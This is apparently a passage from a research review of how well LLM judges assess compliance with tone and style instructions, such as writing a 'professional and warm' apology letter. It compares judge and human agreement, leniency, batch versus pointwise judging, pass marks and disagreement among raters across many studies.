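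The judge of the short stories probably looks better than it should because, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos point out, they compared it with the combined human judgment. It scored slightly higher than the human raters on genre (82.7% against 80.6%) and style (91.7% against 89.3%), and slightly lower on tone. Its task was also easier than checking an instruction. It had to label each story as humorous, somber or neutral, and "style" meant mostly description, action or dialogue. A judge that can recognise a somber story may still be unable to tell whether an apology is warm enough.

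Agreement on easy items can also hide a judge's tendency to pass almost every response. In the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged seven models, including some small ones, and passed each on the tone constraint at least 99% of the time. It scored responses from 1 to 10, and a score in the middle of the scale was apparently enough to pass. The high pass rates may therefore reflect the pass mark more than the models' control of tone, though Purpura and colleagues conclude that current models follow such constraints almost perfectly. The experts' ratings could show whether the judge was too lenient on tone, but the paper reports agreement only for all eight constraints together.

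### Which way the errors go

Most of this evidence suggests that judges are more lenient than human raters. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives an example from instruction following in general. In 176 cases, the judge rated a text as strongly related to its instruction when annotators rated it as only weakly related. Many of these texts elaborated on the instruction without carrying it out. Given "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief", which the judge counted as relevant and the annotators counted as a failure. Apart from this pattern, the judge agreed with people about as well on instruction following as on the other criteria, so a single type of mistake can account for a large share of a judge's errors.

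Judges can also be too strict. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested two judges on whether responses agreed with a documented cultural norm. Human annotators approved 59.0% of the responses, while the judges approved 48.6% and 49.5%. The paper's percentages imply that the first judge wrongly approved 2 responses and wrongly rejected 13 in 105 comparisons. It caught 41 of 43 violations, and annotators agreed with 96% of its approvals, but it rejected about a fifth of the responses that they accepted.

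The judge may have been strict because it had a written norm to compare each response with. An instruction to sound warm provides no such text, and a judge that finds no clear breach may be more inclined to approve. This is a guess, since the study did not test tone.

### Compliance and quality

An LLM judge may be much better at assessing compliance ("Is this letter warm?") than quality ("Is this a good letter?"), or the reverse. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had one person and an LLM judge assess both for 30 pairs of stories, deciding which story in each pair followed the constraints better and which was better written.

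The judge and the person picked the same side, or both called a tie, in 19 of the 30 pairs on constraints but only 12 on quality. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.544 for constraints and 0.078 for quality. With 30 pairs and one rater for each, both numbers are very uncertain, but the difference is in the expected direction. Many of the constraints were about things like an exact phrase or a required ending, so 0.544 may overestimate agreement on tone alone.

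When Singh and colleagues swapped the order of the two stories, the judge nevertheless kept its verdict on quality more often (83.3% of pairs) than its verdict on constraints (76.7%). It seems to have had fairly stable preferences about writing, which these readers didn't share. Getting the same verdict from a judge twice is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right.

In a second part of the study, judges matched human ratings of quality more closely. Three people rated 100 stories on five aspects of writing, and Singh and colleagues compared their average ratings with automated scores, most of which came from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The correlations ranged from 0.44 for originality to 0.63 for structure. The raters agreed poorly with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, between 0.04 and 0.23. Averaging three ratings reduces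 the effect of each rater's personal taste, which helps to explain why judges did better here than against single raters.

The messages in the study by Morabito and colleagues are the closest match to the apology letter. Participants worked with a chatbot to write to a furniture dealer about a sales job, and GPT-5 scored the messages from 1 to 5 for naturalness, professionalism, persuasiveness and quality. Its scores correlated at only 0.171 with the average scores of three human raters. With 54 messages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

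Two features of the design pushed this correlation down. GPT-5's average mark for these messages was around 4, so there were few really bad ones to tell apart from the rest. GPT-5 also had the job description and the participants' instructions in its prompt, while the raters saw only the message. The correlation covers all four qualities together, so GPT-5 may have done better or worse on professionalism, the only one that resembles a common tone instruction.

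A good judge can agree with the average human rating better than people agree with one another, because an average is more reliable than the ratings that go into it. In results from Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 reached 0.575 against the average rating on a task that asked participants to reproduce a target image, while individual raters reached only 0.387 with one another. Agreement between people is therefore a less firm ceiling for a judge on such subjective tasks than the paper argues. GPT-5 did not do as well on the messages, so human disagreement alone may not account for its low score there.

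A tone constraint falls between a compliance question and a question about overall quality, because it specifies what to look for but not how much of it is enough. Judges are likely to do better on "professional and warm" than on "well written", but worse than on "mentions the refund".

### Newer judges

The newest judges that Wen and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. No later study repeats the comparison of judges and people on style, but a few are relevant.

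Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other judges against human labels, on which three annotators agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.88). They found that a judge with strong overall results could still be unreliable in the rarer cases where a response violated a constraint or only partly met it. Only 51 of their 653 constraints concern style, a small sample for comparing judges on style.

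*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) used Gemma-4-31b to judge whether sections of a document contained the required content, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels. If that is the F1 for violations, it is about as good as the fresh human team's in IF-RewardBench. If it is the F1 for compliance, a judge that approved everything would score at least 0.73 if 57.5% or more of the items complied.

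The best result on tone comes from *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which the tone may change from one turn to the next. Gemini 3 Flash labeled whether the tone changed and in which direction, following the same guidelines as the human annotators. Its kappa against the annotators' majority verdict was 0.888 for detecting a change and 0.930 for the direction. Both figures are well above the usual range for judgments of style, even though Gemini 3 Flash is not an especially strong model by late 2026 standards.

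The task may be easier because the judge can compare replies within a conversation, such as a curt reply with the friendly one before it. A judge rating the warmth of a single apology letter has no such comparison. A judge could therefore be good at telling which of two letters is warmer but unreliable about whether either is warm enough, which is what a yes-or-no reward depends on.

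## How much human raters disagree among themselves

When an LLM judge approves a letter that a human rater rejects, the judge may have missed an obvious fault. But readers often disagree about warmth, and a second rater might have agreed with the judge. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors, researchers compare the judge with another person doing the same task, as Wen and colleagues did with their fresh human team.

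### A fair comparison

As with the judge of the short stories, this comparison favours the judge if it measures the judge against the raters' combined verdict but each rater against only one other rater. A judge that is worse than a human rater can then appear better.

Suppose three people and an LLM judge score the warmth of several hundred apology letters. Half of the variation in each person's scores comes from a view the three people share, and the other half is personal, such as taste or a lapse of attention. The shared view accounts for 40% of the variation in the judge's scores. If the rest of each rater's variation is unrelated to the others', the correlation between two raters' scores is the square root of the product of their shared portions. Two people then correlate at √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and the judge and a person at √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.45.

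Averaging the three people's scores cancels much of the personal part, so the shared view makes up 75% of the variation in the average. The judge's correlation with that average is √(0.4 × 0.75) = 0.55. The judge is the least accurate of the four raters, but comparing this 0.55 with the 0.50 correlation between two people would make it seem more accurate than a person.

The remedy is to hold out one rater and score both that rater and the judge against the average of the other two. The raters' shared view makes up 67% of that average, so the held-out rater scores 0.58 and the judge scores 0.52.

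### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used this matched comparison on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4, rated each answer on three criteria. One criterion, "task quality", covers requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two as subjective: linguistic acceptability (whether the language reads as correct and natural) and hallucinations (made-up content).

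The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% of the level among people, compared with 88% on task quality. A developer who had only the judges' scores would not have seen the problem.

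For task quality, whether the judges or people do better depends on the comparison. The judges' agreement is 0.418, below the 0.474 between two people, but it rises to 0.519 when they are compared with the average of all three raters. In the matched comparison, the held-out person again does better than the average judge, but slightly worse than the best single judge.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from the judges. If the raters' departures from their shared view are independent, a judge that matched the shared view perfectly would correlate with one rater at √0.357, or 0.60, on linguistic acceptability. That is the maximum, because the rest of each rater's scores is personal. The actual judges averaged 0.21. Differences among the raters therefore account for about half of the gap between 0.21 and perfect agreement (0.40), and the judges account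 for the other half (0.39). Both parts are smaller on task quality, at 0.31 and 0.27, so the verifiable criterion was easier for both people and judges.

Calling hallucinations subjective is a little odd, since whether an answer contains invented facts is mostly a question of knowledge. Linguistic acceptability is closer to style, but it is still not tone. The contrast between subjective and verifiable criteria also depends on a single verifiable criterion. Judges agreed with one another more than with people in all eight languages, but the difference was 0.227 in Bengali and only 0.005 in Telugu.

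Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 14 judges on health advice, using criteria such as clarity and helpfulness. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings was only 0.093, but the dataset merges the ratings of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed. The low correlation could reflect poor judges, inconsistent annotators or both.

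### Why more judges don't close the gap

Averaging the scores of several weak judges cancels the mistakes they make independently, but not the ones they share. If every judge mistakes exclamation marks for warmth, averaging a hundred of them won't correct the error.

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged every possible combination of their five judges and compared the results with the held-out person. They report angles between sets of scores, treating each set as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of such an angle is the correlation, so the angles convert to these figures:

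| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Averaging two judges' scores was enough to surpass the held-out person on task quality. On the other two criteria, averaging five was not enough, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would be.

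That conclusion is probably too strong. It assumes that each additional judge adds about 0.6 times as much improvement as the one before, but the gains from averaging normally shrink more slowly. Under the standard formula, the correlation between an unlimited panel of judges and one human rater is a single judge's correlation with that rater divided by the square root of the correlation between judges. This gives 0.207/√0.356 = 0.35 on linguistic acceptability and 0.40 on hallucinations. Two people correlate at 0.36 on both, so a very large panel of judges might predict a person's ratings about as well as another person would.

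But a developer can average people's ratings too. By the same formula, the average of an unlimited panel of people would have a correlation of 0.60 with a single rater on both criteria. So averaging helps judges but still leaves them well short of a human panel, because the judges' shared view differs from the human one. For the same reason, agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right about style.

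### Style, content and disputed items

People seem to agree less about style than about content. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) showed three annotators a sample of an author's writing, a request, and two responses, only one of which had used the author's writing as a guide. The annotators agreed 77.9% of the time on which response covered the requested content better, and 64.1% on which matched the author's style better. On a smaller set a month later, the same people agreed 73.6% of the time on content and 61.5% on style.

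The order held up, but the agreement figures are hard to interpret. The annotators could answer that both responses were similar or that neither was good, and "both" was the most common answer. They chose one of the two responses in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases. Much of the agreement therefore consists of people giving the same noncommittal answer, and the figures don't correct for chance.

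*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in ratings of short summaries of what a piece of code does. Human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 on whether a summary covered the right content but only 0.52 on concision and 0.50 on fluency.

An overall figure like this combines clear cases with disputed ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) had already proposed separating items by how much the human raters agreed. He et al. did so for three kinds of software text. Their results for summaries that all three raters scored identically are especially useful, because disagreement among the raters can't explain a judge's low agreement with them. The table gives the judges' agreement with the raters on those summaries, across two programming languages. The last column covers Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and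 GPT-5.5.

| Criterion | GPT-4-turbo | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Fluency | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Concision | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.35 |

The newer models did no better than GPT-4-turbo overall, and all four agreed with people less on fluency and concision than on content. This is fairly good evidence that LLM judges make errors about style that differences among readers don't explain.

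However, it would be unfair to expect a score of 1, because three raters sometimes agree by luck and a fourth might have disagreed. He et al. checked this on commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, where each message had six raters. They used five raters' scores to pick out the undisputed messages, then compared the sixth rater's scores with theirs. The sixth rater's agreement was 0.93 on how well a message described the change and 0.76 on how well it explained the reason for it. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both.

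He and colleagues examined the commit messages whose raters disagreed most about how well they explained the reason for the change. On these messages, they found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and human raters in agreement with the median human rating. GPT-4's agreement was 0.63, and the raters' was 0.57 when each was compared with the median of the others. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's 0.63 exaggerates GPT-4's advantage, because a median is easier to match than one person's rating.

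Even a matched comparison can mislead when items are chosen because certain raters disagreed on them. Those raters will necessarily look inconsistent, and anyone whose ratings weren't used to choose the items will look better. He et al. demonstrated this with disputed code summaries, where GPT-4-turbo seemed far ahead of the raters on content. They put a held-out human in the judge's place and counted summaries as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. The human led by 0.48 in one programming language and 0.39 in the other, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority was therefore not evidence that it judged disputed summaries better than people do.

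### Which people?

Each comparison above used raters from one group. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a dataset with two groups, in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes score the same summaries and compared the models' scores with each group's separately.

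The table gives correlations for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged over the four criteria:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge and expert average | 0.55 |
| Judge and crowd average | 0.04 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.76 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.62 |

Each crowdworker could predict the others' average fairly well, so they were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 on the four criteria. From the smallest judge model to the largest, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

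A developer who hired only the experts would have considered this judge reasonably good, while one who hired only the crowdworkers would have considered it useless. Both would have trusted their ratings because agreement within each group was high.

Different tastes may not be why the crowd's ratings differed from the experts', because the crowd's ratings were little help in telling good summarisation systems from bad ones. Sixteen systems had written the summaries, and which system wrote a summary explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts' ratings. The source article explained another 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, which still leaves most of what the crowdworkers agreed on unexplained.

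Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that either group was right. The two groups had the same instructions, but the experts also rated the summaries a second time after seeing one another's scores. This is only one dataset, and the summaries needed no particular tone, but groups of raters could also disagree about tone. Zeng and colleagues used graduate-level researchers as raters, and a customer waiting for a late parcel may judge warmth differently.

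### Noise or information?

Researchers respond to such disagreement in two main ways. One is to treat it as noise and remove it. Raters get detailed guidelines, and a senior colleague settles any remaining disputes, as in the tests by Zeng and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. A second look can catch things that raters overlook, especially in long responses, and a single label per response is easy to compare with a judge's yes or no.

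Showing experts one another's scores can create the agreement it is supposed to find. In the dataset that Narayanan used, the experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 after they had seen one another's scores. Some may have noticed real mistakes, and others may have given way to their colleagues, but we can't tell from the final figure how much each contributed. A settled label may also reflect the senior colleague's taste more than that of the people who will read the letters.

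The other response is to treat disagreement as information about the text. If 60% of readers find a letter warm, the right answer is 60%, and replacing it with "yes" discards the fact that 40% did not. He and colleagues call the belief in one correct combined label the "ground-truth illusion".

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable, either because the item lacks context or because the criterion is vague. For example, a rater might think that a polite but brief apology could fairly count as warm or not warm, yet most rating forms require the rater to choose one.

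When raters must choose yes or no, their answers don't show who would have accepted either one, and no later analysis can recover that. Suppose 100 people decide whether a letter is warm, and 55 say yes and 45 say no. They may all have had a definite opinion. Or 40 may have been sure it was warm, 30 sure it wasn't, and the other 30 willing to accept either answer, splitting evenly. In the second case, 70 people consider "yes" reasonable, compared with 55 in the first. A developer who wants letters that at least two thirds of readers would accept should pass the letter in the second case and fail it in the first.

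LLM judges also differ in which label they choose when they would accept more than one. When a judge labelled a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. Two judges that would accept the same labels for a text can therefore choose different ones, and the judge that happens to choose as the human raters do will appear more accurate.

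How a test handles disagreement among human raters can change which judge a developer picks. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the comparison used forced choices. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first. Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

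The main weakness of this result is that the existing datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers the raters would have accepted. They based the simulation on the range of doubt they had measured in the judges. If people are usually more certain than the simulation assumed, the usual method does less harm. When the simulated raters had little doubt, methods that compared the full spread of forced choices worked almost as well.

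Their recommendations are easy to apply to tone, though. The simplest is to add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, raters can mark every answer they would accept. For existing data, collecting both kinds of answer on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments. Marking several answers may take more effort and so cost more, and a careless rater's mistakes would still count as opinions.

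### What this means for precision on tone

The usual definition of precision assumes that the raters speak with one voice. Suppose a judge approves 100 apology letters as professional and warm, and five people then read each one. All five accept 60 of the letters, three accept another 20, two accept another 10, and nobody accepts the last 10. The judge's precision depends on what counts as human approval:

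| A letter complies if | Precision |
|---|---|
| All five people accept it | 60% |
| At least three accept it | 80% |
| At least one accepts it | 90% |
| A person picked at random accepts it | 76% |

Someone who regards disagreement as noise would normally report 80%, perhaps after asking a senior colleague to review the 30 disputed letters. A strict colleague could lower the figure to 60%, and a lenient one could raise it to 90%. A precision figure is therefore incomplete without the rule for settling disputes. The five-point scale that Zeng and colleagues used included such a rule, because a score of 3 counted as a violation.

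If disagreement counts as information, 76% is the natural summary, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen reader would agree with an approval. The developer can also choose a stricter rule. A company writing to angry customers might want letters that nearly everyone finds warm, while a novelist asking for a melancholy tone might be happy if half of readers notice it.

The developer could instead specify the audience and measure precision with ratings from people in it. A judge might have 85% precision according to managers and 65% according to customers, and both figures could be correct. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to one group's opinions, its precision for that group would equal that group's compliance rate, the same as if it approved letters at random. Specifying an audience doesn't guarantee good ratings, as Narayanan's crowdworkers suggest, so the developer would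 still need to check that the ratings distinguish better letters from worse ones.

Disagreement also limits precision. A judge that approved only the 80 letters with majority support would have 100% precision by the majority rule, but a randomly chosen reader would still reject a tenth of them. The judge could avoid that only by also rejecting the 20 letters that most, but not all, readers found acceptable.

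## Why judges miss violations of tone and style

LLM judges approve too much even on tasks that have nothing to do with tone. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) studied judges of agents that operate computers and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. LLM judges presumably also approve too much when they assess the tone of an apology letter.

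The same judge misses far fewer violations when it gets the question in a different form, so a general habit can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have suggested several more specific causes. They have tested one directly, judging several constraints in one call, by changing only that. The evidence for the others is mostly indirect, and little of it comes from tone instructions.

### Several constraints in one call

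Zeng and colleagues ran their four judges on soft constraints in both modes, batch (all the constraints of an instruction in one call) and pointwise (one constraint per call):

| Judge | Violation recall, batch (%) | Violation recall, pointwise (%) | Precision, batch (%) | Precision, pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.8 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.1 | 57.5 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
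| Qwen3-32B | 20.9 | 54.7 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 39.3 | 71.8 | 75.8 |

Qwen3-32B apparently caught more violations in pointwise mode while rejecting few additional compliant responses. If it approved 97% of compliant responses in batch mode, as assumed earlier, its pointwise figures imply that it still approved about 96%, whether the reported "precision" is precision or accuracy. Youden's J would then rise from 0.18 to about 0.5, which would mean the judge became much better at telling compliant responses from violations.

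Zeng and colleagues also sorted the results by the number of constraints in the instruction. From one soft constraint to two, precision fell by 2.5 points and violation recall by 5.6 points. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of modes, because instructions with two constraints may differ from those with one in other ways. The drops are also small next to the 34-point gap between the two modes for Qwen3-32B, so most of the loss probably comes with the third and later constraints.

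Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, seem to contradict this. They compared the same two modes and concluded that models which reason at length, including QwQ-32B, usually do better in batch mode, while other models do better in pointwise mode. Their measure was the average of the F1 scores for compliance and for violations. They also report how many constraints in each test set the responses violated, which makes it possible to work out what QwQ-32B did, assuming that each F1 score covers all the constraints in a set together:

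| Test set | Violations caught, pointwise | Violations caught, batch | Compliant approved, pointwise | Compliant approved, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 72% | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| CFBench | 70% | 66% | 89% | 95% |
| TRACE | 64% | 48% | 88% | 95% |

QwQ-32B was more lenient in batch mode on all three sets. Its average F1 score still rose slightly because it wrongly rejected fewer good responses, which are far more common than bad ones. The two papers' results therefore show an effect in the same direction, at least for this judge, but of different sizes. Their conclusions also differ on whether the extra strictness of pointwise judging is worth the false rejections. The sets include hard constraints as well as soft ones, so the figures for tone alone could differ.

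*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment, which kept the response and one criterion fixed and changed only the other criteria in the prompt. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave a criterion the same verdict whether it was judged alone or with the others 88.7% of the time. All the verdicts stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. On answers to research questions, scored from 0 to 4, the average shift grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria also changed some verdicts. Chance explains little of this, because repeated runs of the same task agreed at least 98% of the time.

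The shifts went both ways, however. In one example, adding other criteria raised a response's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factual-support score from 3 to 2. Batch verdicts weren't always worse. Two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in batch mode than in pointwise mode, though GPT-4.1 is itself only a judge. The experiment shows that criteria interfere with one another, but it doesn't explain why the judges that Zeng and colleagues tested shifted towards approval.

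A halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the rating of another, is a poor explanation for the gap between LLM judges and people. Such an effect could make an apology that is the right length and free of mistakes seem warmer than it is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judges that scored student essays on several traits. On both sets of essays where people had rated the same traits, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. The effect may still make judges lenient, but it should do the same to people.

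Newer judges may suffer less from batch mode. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash make about 5,000 judgments each in both modes, on material such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. They compared each judge's accuracy in the two modes on nine sets, giving 27 comparisons. The modes were within 5 points of each other in 16 comparisons, 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed clear differences, 2 favouring each mode. The judges wrote a third to a half less reasoning in batch mode, apparently with little loss of accuracy. But accuracy can stay level while violation recall falls, and few of these criteria resemble a tone instruction.

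### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose a model writes, "We are sorry that your order arrived late. We have refunded the delivery charge and hope you will shop with us again." Two readers could agree that this letter is polite, apologises once, ends on a friendly note, and doesn't mention the trouble the delay caused. One might still think it is warm enough for a business letter, while the other fails it because they expect a warm letter to acknowledge the customer's trouble.

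The effect on a judge's measured reliability can be large. Suppose both readers give 100 letters identical scores for warmth, from 1 to 5, but one passes letters from 3 upwards and the other from 4 upwards:

| Warmth score | Letters | Pass mark of 3 | Pass mark of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 8 | fail | fail |
| 3 | 22 | pass | fail |
| 4 or 5 | 70 | pass | pass |

If the human rater is the stricter reader and the judge is the more lenient one, the judge catches 8 of the 30 violations (27%). Of the 92 letters the judge passes, the rater also passes 70, so the judge's precision is 76%. Qwen3-32B in batch mode has similar figures, even though this judge sees exactly what the rater sees in every letter. *TinyJudge* gives the human raters' pass mark as 4, but a judge that answers yes or no has to choose its own.

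Nobody has measured how much of the gap on tone comes from the pass mark, but judges do differ in strictness on other tasks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences in strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in essay scores, and judges' differing views of particular essays accounted for 14.3%.

Judges can also be stricter than people. On six of the seven sets of items with graded scales that Rao and Callison-Burch used, all three LLM judges gave lower average scores than the human raters. The gap was widest on essays by learners of English. The raters gave 36.3% of these essays one of the top two scores on a five-level scale, while no judge gave those scores to more than 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. They call this explanation exploratory because they based it on a review of the judges' errors and did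 not test it in an experiment.

The results for Decider, a model from Perplexity that returns a probability for each permitted answer, show how much a judge's measured error can depend on how human scores are rounded. Nearly half of the average human scores for the essays fell exactly halfway between two levels. Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low when those averages were rounded up, but almost exactly right when they were rounded down.

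A few examples in the prompt can change how strict a judge is. *UDHRBench* (2026) had judges decide whether responses were consistent with human rights. Without examples, one judge, Fanar, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged a good response. With examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. Across all the judges, examples didn't consistently improve agreement with the human labels, which suggests that the examples affected the judges' strictness more than their ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Fanar's figures are hard to interpret, though, because it refused to judge many of the worst responses.

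### What counts for how much

A request for a "professional and warm" letter combines two qualities that can conflict. Judges might agree on how professional and how warm a letter is but still disagree on whether the balance is right.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better overall. In separate calls, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or empathy. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other more insightful.

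The 85.9% figure probably overstates how much the judges agree. It excludes two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the responses, and it includes only comparisons in which each judge's answer stayed the same when the order was swapped, which removes many close calls. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most to the overall choice, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

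Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute mattered to a judge by finding the weights that best predicted the judge's overall choices. Suppose letter A is warmer, letter B is more formal, and they are otherwise equal. A judge with a weight of 2 on warmth and 1 on formality gives A a net score of 2 − 1 = 1, which the method's logistic function converts to a 73% chance of choosing A. A judge with the reverse weights has a 27% chance of choosing A, even though both judges see the same difference between the letters.

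The fitted weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Estimates from two halves of one judge's data agreed closely (reliability between 0.91 and 0.99), while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. The correlation was about as low (0.58) when all the weights were estimated from one shared set of attribute judgments, so differences in the judges' attribute judgments don't explain the low correlation.

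The weights also differed from those that best matched outside labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments but fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. This is fairly strong evidence that judges' priorities cause some of their disagreement with the labels. However, some labels recorded the preferences of other AI systems or the answers to benchmark questions, rather than human preferences.

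*JudgeProfile* did not test tone instructions. Its judges chose the better of two responses, while a judge of tone usually has to say whether a single response complies. The same mechanism could easily apply to tone, though this is an inference from the paper's results. A judge that gives a lot of weight to clarity and little to empathy would pass many clear but cold letters.

### A preference for model-like prose

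Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared how people and an LLM judge rated 200 short stories. People had written 100 of them for an existing collection, and five language models had written the other 100. The readers and the judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it. The table gives some of the average scores:

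| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. People scored them significantly higher on only two, elaboration and authenticity, with no significant difference on the other nine. The judge also gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so its scores on those six could not distinguish good AI stories from bad ones.

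The judge seems to have scored predictable text higher. Tutone and colleagues used the judge's own model to measure each story's perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. The judge's scores for all 11 qualities tended to fall as perplexity rose. Oddly, the link was stronger for originality and novelty than for surprise and creativity. Human scores also tended to be lower for less predictable stories, but only slightly.

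The judge also scored creativity differently from people. People's creativity scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and had no clear relation to surprise. This fits the finding in *JudgeProfile* that judges have their own priorities, although the correlations are hard to interpret because so many scores are at the top of the scale.

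The study shows that this judge favored the AI stories more than people did, but it doesn't show why. The two groups of stories differed in many ways, and Tutone and colleagues didn't vary one feature at a time. They also didn't ask the judge whether a story followed an instruction. A judge that favors smooth, predictable prose might overlook that a story lacks the requested tone, but nobody has shown that this happens.

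In training, the same policy writes all the responses that compete for a reward. A judge's general preference for machine-written text would therefore matter only if some responses were more typical of a language model than others and the judge passed them more readily for that reason.

### Reading the instruction loosely

A judge may also accept a response that discusses what was requested without doing it, like the definition of "belief" in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. In that study, the judge and the annotators disagreed about 371 of 1,188 texts, and the 176 cases described earlier make up almost half of those disagreements.

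The judge and the annotators had the same written instructions and the same three-point scale, so different guidelines can't explain the gap. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and only one of them rated each text. They found the pattern by reading the cases afterwards, and they call it common but give no count. There is good evidence that the judge, OLMo2-32B, read instructions more loosely than these researchers did, but that is only one judge, and far from the strongest available.

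Similarly, *OSReward* found that the most common mistake across many judges was accepting an unfinished task as a success. This mistake accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

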